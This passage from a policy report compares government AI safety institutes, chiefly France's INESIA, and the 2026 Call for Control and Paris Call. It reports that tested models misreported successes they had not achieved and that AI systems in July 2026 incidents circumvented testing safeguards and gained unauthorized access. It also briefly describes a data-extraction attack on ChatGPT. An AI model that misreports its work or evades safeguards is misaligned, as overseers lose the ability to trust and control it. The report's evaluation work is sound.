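No government is publicly known to have accepted another country's test in place of its own. The closest they have come is dividing the work within the joint exercises. Singapore ran the models for all ten languages and the other institutes marked the answers, so they did not each have to run the models again. Kenya could check Kiswahili and Canada could check Farsi, Telugu and Cantonese, which would have been difficult for Singapore to do alone. The institutes have therefore shown that they can share tools, translations and staff time, which helps small teams, though less than accepting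 one another's conclusions would.

That work may still lead to mutual acceptance. Weights and measures became comparable because laboratories found out why their instruments disagreed, and the joint exercises have begun to do the same for AI. Acceptance would be most valuable in the EU market, because the EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most capable models. Under the Act's code of practice, evaluations should be reproducible and reflect real conditions. Singapore could help companies meet that standard for simple tests of a model's knowledge. For tests of agents, it would first have to explain to European officials why the same model scored 40 per cent in Singapore and 8 per cent in Korea.

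## France's case for pooling public experts on AI evaluation and security

France joined the International Network in November 2024 without an institute of its own. On 31 January 2025, ten days before the AI Action Summit in Paris, Clara Chappaz, the junior minister for AI and digital affairs, announced the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA). The government put four public bodies that already worked on AI under one name instead of opening a laboratory or recruiting a new team. It believed France had the experts it needed but had not organised them.

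### Four members and no legal personality

Two government services lead INESIA. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) coordinates security policy for the prime minister, and the Directorate-General for Enterprise (DGE), part of the economy ministry, supports French industry. INESIA's four members do the technical work.

ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, knows how attackers break into computer systems. A committee chairman in the Assemblée nationale, parliament's lower house, explained at a hearing that ANSSI belongs to the SGDSN and protects the state's own systems. Inria, the national institute for computing research, contributes scientists and links to universities. LNE (2025), the national measurement and testing laboratory, reported more than 15 years' experience and 1,500 evaluations of AI systems in language, images and robotics. PEReN, the economy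 ministry's team of digital regulation experts, has worked with an Inria project that studies how platforms such as Amazon and Airbnb set prices and rank offers.

Suppose a ministry wants an AI agent to answer citizens' emails. ANSSI could try to hijack the agent with hidden instructions, and LNE could design a test that gives the same result when repeated. Inria could work out why the agent fails, and PEReN could explain to a regulator what the failure means. None of the four could do all of this well alone.

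INESIA has no legal personality, and the state created no new entity, as Fabien Le Voyer, the director of Inria's AI programme, explained in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025). It therefore can't employ people, own computers or sign contracts in its own name. Its experts stay on their employers' payrolls, and a company that wanted to show it an unreleased model would have to make an agreement with one of the members or with the state. INESIA also has no power to compel companies.

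The members could already cooperate without INESIA. Le Voyer said they had worked together on evaluation for over a year under earlier bilateral agreements. A week after the launch, ANSSI presented an analysis of the cyber risks to AI systems, co-signed by the other three members and 19 foreign partners. They must have done most of that work before INESIA existed. INESIA added a common strategy and a French representative in the Network.

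INESIA seems to have received no money of its own at its launch. LNE described it as "supported by France2030", a five-year, €54 billion public investment plan that was already running. In his foreword to a government dossier, Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de la France une puissance de l’IA* (6 February 2025), Prime Minister François Bayrou gave a figure of €360 million for AI research centres but none for INESIA. A grant from France 2030 may have covered some joint projects, but the members probably paid for most of the work from their ordinary budgets.

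### What Institut Montaigne had asked for

A year earlier, the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne had proposed something much bigger in *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024). In it, Milo Rignell argued that France had fallen behind Britain, the United States and Singapore. He wrote that French initiatives on AI evaluation lacked coherence, and that none of them tested large general-purpose models or had the staff and money to do so.

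He proposed that the government first set up an evaluation centre in the first half of 2024, inside an existing body such as LNE, which had about fifteen people evaluating AI. The centre would need long-term funding for 40 to 50 evaluators and at least ten people to help companies. Parliament would later turn it into an independent authority that also supervised general-purpose AI.

Rignell argued for the centre because it could warn the intelligence services about dangerous models, share findings with foreign institutes, and cover French companies' costs of complying with the EU's AI Act. He thought covering these costs would give the companies an advantage over large foreign competitors. He also expected France to benefit from an agreement at the Bletchley summit to let some governments test models before release. This was optimistic, because the Bletchley texts recorded plans and gave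 no government a right of access.

Rignell's argument for independence was stronger. Governments want their countries to lead in AI, so they may be tempted to play down its risks and cut spending on evaluation. He therefore preferred an independent authority to an agency attached to the government, such as ANSSI. He compared AI with nuclear safety, where France had an independent regulator with a budget of €68 million and a separate expert institute with €288 million. Most of that money went to research and evaluation. He accepted that the comparison was limited.

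The government's commission on generative AI had a broader, more economic brief. Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, gave it six months to propose changes to the national strategy that would put France at the forefront of AI, according to her office. Its co-chairs were Philippe Aghion, an economist who specialises in innovation, and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, an elite university.

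Institut Montaigne had consulted Bouverot, Le Voyer, an official from the DGE and the national AI coordinator, so the people who shaped INESIA very probably knew the think tank's proposal. They adopted the idea of combining scattered expertise without adding another public body, which Rignell had also wanted to avoid. They also tasked INESIA with serving national security, supporting regulation and working with foreign institutes.

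But they left out the long-term funding, the 50 to 60 posts and the independent authority. They also put the SGDSN and the DGE in charge, so INESIA is closer to the government than Rignell recommended. The closest equivalent to his evaluation centre was a May 2024 partnership between Inria and LNE. LNE (2024) announced that the partners would develop methods for evaluating general-purpose models and provide testing facilities for companies and public bodies.

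### The reasons given at the launch

The economy ministry's announcement, quoted in Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), put national security first, presenting the institute as "guaranteeing national security in this field". No small group of experts can guarantee that, and the quoted passages don't identify an enemy, a weapon or a type of attack. The choice of the SGDSN, France's defence and security secretariat, as co-leader is better evidence that national security was a real motive. None of the other five governments put its institute under such a secretariat.

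Politicians preferred to justify INESIA by citing public confidence in AI. Bayrou wrote that AI caused fears, mistrust and "legitimate" reluctance, and he presented INESIA as a way to create trust. Chappaz hoped it would "enable all the people to use AI in confidence". LNE made the economic link explicit by calling public trust fundamental to the widespread adoption of AI.

Karteek Alahari, Inria's deputy scientific director for AI, made a more careful version of this argument in the same interview as Le Voyer. If researchers can't evaluate new models, he said, they can't explain to companies or the public how to use them and "why to use them (or not)". His argument leaves room for evaluations that discourage people from using a bad product. It also requires INESIA to publish its findings, which may be difficult because a security secretariat helps lead it.

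Le Voyer gave most weight to regulation. He said INESIA differed from other safety institutes because it worked within the AI Act, so its work would extend beyond security and advanced models. It would provide measures and test methods for Articles 8 to 15, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, for qualities such as robustness, cybersecurity and transparency. A regulator can't check whether a recruitment tool is accurate enough, for example, without an agreed way to measure accuracy. The need for these methods became less urgent in 2026, when the EU postponed the requirements until at least December 2027.

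The ministry also linked INESIA to the Seoul Declaration and wanted France to "play a full role" in the Network. The declaration did not oblige France to create an institute, but France had joined the Network and was about to host the next summit, so not having one would have been awkward. This probably explains the date of the announcement better than any of the other reasons.

### "Évaluation" and "sécurité"

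The institute's name uses *sécurité* rather than *sûreté*, the usual French word for this kind of safety. French specialists tend to use *sûreté* for protection against accidents and failures, as in nuclear safety, and *sécurité* for protection against hostile acts. Institut Montaigne had called the British and American bodies *instituts de sûreté de l'IA*. *Sécurité* suits a body that sits under a defence secretariat and has a cybersecurity agency among its members. The French government chose the word shortly before Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name.

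However, the distinction is not strict, because *sécurité* can also mean safety in everyday French. Campus France and LNE apparently translated the same official sentence, but Campus France rendered the Network's first aim as "security" and LNE rendered it as "safety". The name therefore covers both meanings and does not show that France had no interest in accidents.

"Évaluation" comes first and is broader still, because it covers how well a model works as well as how dangerous it is. One of the earliest projects that Le Voyer linked to INESIA was a public ranking of language models on tests in French, including questions from the *baccalauréat*, the school-leaving exam. The ranking helps French companies choose a model but has little to do with national security.

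### "A first in Europe"

Bayrou called INESIA "une première en Europe". Taken literally, this was wrong, because the British institute and the EU AI Office already existed.

He may have meant that France was the first EU member state with a national institute, which is more plausible because no other member state had joined the Network. But this claim had already caused some confusion. In December 2024, almost two months before France announced INESIA, a review of the national AI strategy on ActuIA, a French AI news site, described France as the only member state in the Network "and thus to have an AI Safety Institute".

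### INESIA's work by the end of 2026

INESIA presented its work at a scientific conference on 7 December 2026, more than 22 months after its launch. By then it was describing its purpose mostly in terms of security. According to ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*, all the work presented was meant to help the state respond to AI's risks to national security. It had four strands:

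- Cybersecurity: how far models can help to attack a computer system.
- AI agents. ANSSI's summary repeats the description of the cybersecurity strand here, probably by mistake, but it adds that the results inform advice on deploying agents safely.
- Chemical and biological risks: how much sensitive knowledge models give away.
- Information manipulation: how models respond to competing accounts in public debate. The state wants to use this work to detect foreign influence campaigns.

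Regulation was now a supporting aim, with the work also helping apply the AI Act at European level. The summary does not mention public confidence. A cybersecurity agency would naturally emphasise security, but the four strands themselves are much narrower than the programme Le Voyer described in 2025.

Three of the members, ANSSI, Inria and PEReN, published a technical report on AI and cybersecurity the same day. The tests involved flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system that many servers use), a forged signature and a replica of a road tunnel, where AI models took control of the fans. According to *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux* (Boero, 2026), the models impressed the testers but also ran into difficulties, and some reported successes they had not achieved. Testers therefore have to check the target to confirm that an attack worked, which is easier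 with a physical replica because they can see whether the fans respond.

The same three bodies worked with CNIL, the data protection authority, to release PANAME, a free tool for checking whether a model has memorised personal data. CNIL is not a member of INESIA. In *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*, Lausson (2026) explains the danger with a known attack on ChatGPT, in which asking it to repeat the word "poem" was enough to make it reveal data. A company could use the tool to look for such leaks before releasing a model. These leaks are closer to the everyday problems that Bayrou and Chappaz had in mind.

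The government also had a diplomatic reason to publicise the work. France is far behind the United States and China in building models, and Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes the country as seeking influence in AI safety instead, with INESIA's expertise as its main asset.

AI had meanwhile moved up the security agenda. On 14 October 2026, President Macron held a defence council, a meeting where he and senior ministers decide on security, devoted entirely to AI. Yet Loupia (2026) pointed out in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* that the National Assembly had still not debated the bill that would impose new cybersecurity duties on companies, nearly two years after the EU's deadline.

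New funding followed, but apparently not for INESIA itself. Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). Le Voyer had listed Inria-led research of this kind among INESIA's missions, so INESIA should benefit. The government also announced a €200 million cybersecurity plan, with about €130 million for using AI in cyber defence. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : 130 M€ fléchés vers l’IA défensive* (2026) lists quantum-resistant encryption, telecoms security and support for French firms among the other uses. Better defences would reduce the harm from a dangerous model but would not help the government identify which models are dangerous.

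### Whether coordination is enough

The case for coordination rests partly on a shortage of evaluators. The EU AI Office struggled to hire them, and a separate French institute would have had to recruit from ANSSI, Inria and LNE or compete with them for the same people. Without coordination, the four members might also have built the same tests separately. The cybersecurity report shows that they can produce joint work requiring several kinds of expertise without a budget like the British institute's.

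However, a body that borrows all its experts can't decide how they spend their time. If ANSSI faces a large cyberattack, its staff will have to deal with that first. ANSSI describes INESIA's team as researchers and engineers from the four members but doesn't say how many there are. A similar structure slowed Japan's institute, and the Japanese government responded by increasing its funding and planning to add staff.

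Korea's institute had a tiny team of evaluators, but they worked for it directly and had tested dozens of models. INESIA's members may have tested many models too, and some results may be secret. But if INESIA was meant to reassure the public, 22 months was a long time to wait for a technical report. Its aims for 2027 include stronger evaluation methods and French expertise in attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, so its leaders evidently think it still lacks capacity.

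Cour des comptes (2025), the national audit court, found that France began the second phase of its national AI strategy in 2023 without any prior evaluation, though the state put €1.1 billion into it. The full report also criticises complicated management by many bodies and incomplete tracking of the budget. These criticisms concern the strategy as a whole, but INESIA could easily have the same problems because it has two leaders, four members and no budget of its own, which would make it hard for auditors to work out what it costs.

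More money would not settle Rignell's worry about independence. The DGE helps lead INESIA and is also responsible for supporting French industry, including Mistral, the AI company whose success Bayrou praised in the foreword announcing INESIA. A harsh evaluation of a Mistral model would therefore embarrass part of INESIA's leadership. The SGDSN has less reason than the DGE to protect a company, but a stronger motive to keep results secret.

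Coordination also works better for some dangers than for others. In cybersecurity, ANSSI already had specialists and a legal mandate, so INESIA could build on an established team. But none of INESIA's four members specialises in biology or chemistry, so it needs outside scientists to judge whether a model's answer would really help someone make a weapon, and it can't hire them itself.

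## What evidence was cited, and how much catastrophic risk counted

All six governments agreed at Bletchley in November 2023 that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but only Korea mentioned a danger of that kind in the main text that launched its institute. France's economy ministry spoke only of national security in general when it announced the French institute, INESIA, and most of the other governments were just as vague. By December 2026, INESIA was testing how much AI models reveal about chemical and biological weapons.

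### Six launch texts compared

| Government and text | Catastrophic harm named | Evidence cited | Estimate of risk or benefit | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Commission decision, January 2024 | None | None; footnotes cite EU laws and policy papers | None | Harm to public interests and rights, set against AI's benefits |
| Japan, economy ministry release, February 2024 | None | None | None | Growing international interest in AI safety |
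| Singapore, designation of the institute, May 2024 | None | None | None | Gaps in AI safety science |
| Canada, launch release, November 2024 | None | Unnamed experts; Yoshua Bengio | None, only figures on the size of the AI sector | Misuse in disinformation, cyberattacks and elections |
| Korea, launch release, November 2024 | Loss of control over AI | No study or incident | None | Risks from technical limits, misuse and loss of control |
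| France, economy ministry announcement, January 2025 | None | None | None | National security |

Canada came closest to citing evidence. Bengio, a leading expert, warned about the speed of frontier AI development, but the government did not point to any research behind his warning.

The lack of estimates is easier to excuse, because nobody in 2024 could reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. A government could still have worked out what its institute would need to achieve to justify its cost. Canada's institute costs about C$10 million a year. If an AI disaster would cost C$100 billion, the institute would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of that disaster by one in 10,000. This calculation requires an estimate of how much the institute lowers the risk, but not of how likely the disaster is. The economic case requires a similar figure, such as the number of firms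 that would adopt AI because the institute exists. None of the six governments offered either figure.

The five countries and the EU could argue that finding evidence was the institutes' job. In the Seoul Statement of Intent of May 2024, their leaders acknowledged "the need for a reliable, interdisciplinary, and reproducible body of evidence" to inform policy (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). They also intended to use shared assessments such as the International AI Safety Report to guide their policies. A government founding an institute can still cite the existing evidence and admit its gaps, as it would when founding a laboratory to study a new disease, though it would be unfair to expect the institute's own results before it opens.

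The table depends heavily on the choice of texts. Canada's entry for catastrophic harm would change if it were based on the minister's briefing note from the same month, which mentions biological weapons. The EU's would change if it were based on the AI Act, adopted five months after the Commission's decision. Translation adds some doubt, particularly for France, because *sécurité* can mean either security or safety.

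The launch texts are an imperfect guide to how seriously governments took AI's dangers. Japan's economy ministry named no harms, but it listed the police and the defence ministry among the participants. In 2024 Korea wrote of losing control over AI, but almost two years later its institute had only six people testing models.

### What comparative studies add

Researchers have mostly compared the institutes by what they do. Araujo and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, group the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". The governments' reasons for creating them suggest a different grouping, since Britain wanted to find out what the most advanced models could do, while Japan acted because other countries were taking an interest.

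Araujo and colleagues described evaluation as central to all three institutes, but Japan's Cabinet Office later found that the Japanese one could not test models by itself. Japan's stated aim of keeping up with its partners turned out to be a better guide to what its institute would do. A government can meet that aim with a small office that attends the meetings and publishes compatible guidance. This is only one case, and a shortage of money and specialists also limited the Japanese institute.

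Araujo and colleagues also report the opposite criticism, that the first institutes specialised too narrowly and might duplicate the work of existing bodies. These critics would welcome Canada's research on fake evidence and dialects. In its 2024 study of the International Network, the American think tank CSIS addressed the problem of differing aims and urged the members to agree on the Network's goals.

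### Why the launch texts left out dangers named at summits

Governments did not always name severe dangers in the texts they wrote for one another. The Seoul Statement of Intent, the summit text that deals most directly with the institutes, mentions "AI harms and safety incidents" but not weapons, loss of control or catastrophe. Governments had named such dangers at Bletchley, and their ministers did so again in Seoul the day after the Statement, but in texts about the technology and its risks. When they wrote about institutions, they focused on science, cooperation and shared benefits. This difference in subject partly explains why the Statement leaves out the severe dangers.

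Some of the remaining differences in how governments described the risks depended on their audience, and the evidence for this is strongest in Canada. In November 2024, officials gave the minister lines about biological weapons to use if questioned, while the public release mentioned election interference. The same department wrote both within two weeks, so a change of policy probably doesn't explain the difference. But Korea's government told its public about the risk of losing control of AI, so not all governments thought such risks were too frightening or strange for a press release.

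Governments' stated reasons also varied with the ministry in charge. Canada's institute belongs to an innovation department, Singapore's answers to an agency that promotes the digital industry, and both governments gave economic reasons for their spending. France put a defence secretariat in joint charge and listed national security first. Japan offers the clearest comparison because two parts of its government wrote about the same institute. In January 2026 the economy ministry said it expected funding the institute to increase private investment in AI. In April the Cabinet Office wanted the institute to prevent incidents that threaten lives, property or national security. Korea is again an exception, since its science ministry mentioned loss of control despite being keen on exports.

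The evidence is mostly against the explanation that these governments had little reason to publicise the danger because they had few frontier developers at home, and so could not inspect the most dangerous models or do anything about them. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs argued that Canada should specialise in the most severe risks because it was unlikely to produce the next OpenAI. Norway, Finland, Kenya and Singapore also signed a September 2026 call by governments for control of frontier AI, while the United States and China, which have the leading developers, did not.

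Officials may also have avoided claims that experts disputed. Korean experts were divided, and in ETRI's 2024 survey only about one in ten chose artificial general intelligence as the greatest threat to human survival. CIFAR, which runs much of Canada's research, decided to leave the question of human survival for later. But the Korean government named loss of control as a risk despite the disagreement. EU lawmakers also put weapons and loss of control into the AI Act, five months after the Commission had left them out of its decision. No new evidence had settled the argument in that time. The two EU texts had different purposes. The Commission's decision set up an office, while the Act had to define which risks companies must manage.

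Audience and ministry are therefore the best-supported explanations, but neither explains Korea's case. Disagreement over the evidence probably made officials more cautious without determining what they wrote.

### The Network's new name

The governments' preference for measured, economic language also affected the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which its members renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Their stated reason was that shared ways of measuring AI would build trust and help people adopt it with confidence. Canada made a similar argument for its own institute.

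A further, practical reason was that the old name did not describe several of the most important members. Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, and the EU and France had never had a body called a safety institute.

"Measurement" is also a more neutral word than "safety". Governments that want to help exporters and governments that fear biological weapons can both support it, because the name doesn't specify what the members measure. This helps keep the members together, but gives the Network no specific duty to work on the most serious dangers. Its first common guidance, issued in July 2026, does not cover studies of whether AI helps people do harm, or tests of the safeguards meant to prevent it, probably because such tests are hard to agree on. The members had already tested models' hacking skills together in 2025, and nothing suggests that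 the new name stopped work of that kind.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 gave governments a set of real incidents, which they had not had in 2024. Hsiao (2026) reports in *AI researchers urge international safeguards* that more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies then called for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development if the risks outpaced human oversight.

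On 21 September, as leaders gathered for the United Nations General Assembly, a group led by Norway and Finland published a short joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories began with AI's potential to improve lives, advance science and strengthen economies. As evidence for concern, they cited AI systems that had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", and warnings from leading scientists and executives that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks.

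None of the six launch texts had cited an incident. The leaders did not name the companies or describe what happened, but a reader in September 2026 would have recognised the events. They described the danger with more restraint than governments had at Bletchley, writing of "serious risks to safety and security" rather than "catastrophic" harm. They did not mention weapons or mass casualties, or estimate how likely any harm was.

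This restraint fits the evidence. The incidents showed that models could act outside their permitted limits and break into other people's systems, which is directly relevant to loss of control. But they do not show how likely a model is to escape human control permanently or kill large numbers of people.

The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should develop open safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
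- Governments should coordinate standards and reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

The leaders asked companies for "mandatory" testing but did not specify who would make it compulsory. Of the six governments, only the EU can already require evaluations by law. Canada's Mark Carney and Singapore's Lawrence Wong signed the call, although neither country's institute has the power to impose testing.

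Canada, Singapore and the European Commission were among the first signatories of the statement, but France, Japan and Korea were not. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission as signatories on 22 September, and listed France, Japan, Britain, the United States, China and India among those missing. Ursula von der Leyen's signature committed only the Commission, not the member states. Other leaders could still endorse the statement later.

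France's absence did not mean it opposed stricter control. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, reported that President Macron was among the leaders who pressed for stronger controls at the UN the next day, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, the institute's head, Aguirre (2026), welcomed the week's appeals but thought them inadequate. He wanted licences for AI developers, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to self-improving AI. He described the leaders as calling for action on "catastrophic risks", a stronger term than they had used in the statement.

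### Who supplies the evidence

Singapore's prime minister, Wong, noted when the signatories met online on 28 October that governments and businesses use frontier models but have to rely on the companies that build them to learn how safe they are (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). For example, the public learned of the July incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

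Companies have mixed motives when they report danger, because a frightening disclosure can bring stricter rules but can also advertise a model's power. Wong did not accuse them of acting on either motive. He proposed a pilot scheme modelled on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. Participating countries would agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then test a secure way to exchange it. Users could also report serious failures, including ones that caused no harm and that no existing rule requires anyone to report.

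Such a scheme could supply some of the figures missing from the 2024 texts. If institutes knew how often agents exceed their permissions and how many attempts the safeguards stop, they could see whether the problem was growing. They could still learn little from a count of near misses about an event that has never happened, and the figures would be useless unless companies reported honestly.

Wong kept Singapore's economic aims alongside safety. The day after signing the September statement, he wrote that AI "holds tremendous promise, but it must always remain under human control and oversight", according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). The G7's digital ministers also discussed the safety of frontier AI on 20 October. Their chair's statement left open the possibility of a high-level expert group, according to 春夏冬's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明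 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* ("G7 Digital Ministers: Chair's Statement on Frontier AI Safety, Expert High-Level Group an Option") (2026).

### The Paris Call

Macron gathered another group on 9 November, this time with companies among the signatories. The Élysée's published text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), emphasises adoption much more than the September statement does. The signatories said they aimed to lay "the necessary foundations for safe adoption". They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a particular focus on loss of control and on misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

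The Paris Call therefore combines two arguments that the 2024 texts had mostly kept separate. It treats severe danger as something to evaluate and wider adoption as a benefit of good evaluation. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch copy of the text, the signatories wanted independent evaluation "to foster the necessary trust among all stakeholders and enable wider adoption of AI". They also recognised that the renamed Network could help make evaluation results comparable across countries, so governments still gave it a role in work on loss of control despite its neutral name.

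Two of the promises could make a practical difference to the institutes. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Korea's institute had published almost none of its results by the middle of 2026, and the Network's members had hidden the names of the models they tested jointly. Developers also promised to have ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, where the need is most obvious after the July incidents.

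But developers promised to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories set no deadlines. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the text was too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Paris text also contains less evidence than the September one. The signatories wrote of sharing information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" but did not mention any that had happened. They instead cited earlier initiatives, including the September statement and a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, where the heads of leading AI companies warned of the risks their technology posed to humanity (Japan Today's *AI leaders warn U.N. of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). Anthropic and OpenAI, which were among the companies that gave this warning, then helped decide the response by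 signing the Paris Call.

It is harder to establish whether Japan signed, but it probably joined after the first list of countries came out. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, not including Japan, and leaves the statement open to new endorsements. Ziegler reported on 11 November that Takaichi had not signed, but the Dutch list, published on 10 November, has nine countries, including Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. The Dutch and French copies also list "verification" as an urgent priority, while the Canadian copy does not, which suggests that Canada posted an earlier version.

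Takaichi's remarks support that reading. According to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), she spoke online and said that loss of control and the use of advanced AI in cyberattacks were new security challenges that made international cooperation essential. She also wanted countries to discuss how to encourage innovation while dealing with risks.

| Government | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
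|---|---|---|
| EU (Commission) | Signed | Not listed |
| Japan | Not listed | On the Dutch list, not the Canadian one |
| Canada | Signed | Signed |
| Singapore | Signed | Not listed |
| Korea | Not listed | Not listed |
| France | Not listed | Signed, as host |

Only Canada is certain to have signed both. Korea, the only one of the six governments to name loss of control when it launched its institute, appears on none of these lists. It may have joined later or preferred other channels, and its institute was already testing models for security risks. Signatures are a weak measure of concern because a leader may decline to sign for diplomatic reasons.

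### Whether trust and innovation were good grounds for funding

Supporters of the economic arguments can point out that these arguments appealed to industry ministries, companies and researchers who might have resisted a body founded on fear of disaster. Canada's institute survived the failure of the AI bill and a change of prime minister, and then received more money. A government that had based its case on catastrophe in 2024 would have been asked for proof, with no major incident to cite. The institutes also already had staff and foreign contacts when the July incidents happened. If governments had waited for agreement on the gravest risks, they would have had to start from nothing.

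The economic case was still less certain than it looked. Governments could make it without relying on a disputed forecast of disaster, but they had to assume that safety work raises trust and that trust raises use, and both assumptions were doubtful. The experiments with labels gave mixed results, and many Canadian firms avoided AI because they saw no use for it. Officials may have preferred the economic forecasts because errors in them would not lead to an inquiry, and because they were more pleasant than forecasts of disaster.

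A more serious objection is that the reason for funding an institute can influence what it studies. An institute meant to reassure the public has good reason to study deepfakes and biased chatbots, while one meant to help exporters would put advice on foreign rules first. In either case, few people would notice if it did little work on biological weapons. The evidence that this happens is suggestive. Canada's first long research projects dealt with everyday harms, and Japan's institute spent its early years on guidance for companies. But Korea's institute, which had the most commercial purpose, moved towards testing for weapons and cyberattacks. Staff, foreign partners and events also shape the work.

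Critics also fear that budgets justified by growth will fall when governments lose interest in safety as a route to growth. This has not yet happened in Canada, Japan or Korea, where safety budgets have grown or are due to grow. But investment in AI was heavy in these years, so they don't show what would happen in a slump. Japan's increase also followed an order that Takaichi justified by citing growing unease about AI's safety. Japan seems to have committed more money in response to alarm than it had for the promise of trust, but alarm can fade as quickly as economic optimism, especially if a few years pass without a serious incident.

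How an institute's success is measured may matter more than the size of its budget. If an institute finds that a popular model gives real help to someone building a weapon, and the developer withdraws the model for six months, the institute has done its job, but private investment and business use may both fall. An official who had promised higher investment, as Japan's economy ministry did, would have to report a disappointing year.

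Trust and innovation were therefore reasonable grounds for opening an institute, but they are a poor basis for deciding what it should test. A government can use the economic case to justify the budget and choose the most important tests separately. The EU comes closest to doing this, because its code of practice names four severe risks that signatories must always consider, regardless of the Commission's hopes for AI-driven growth.
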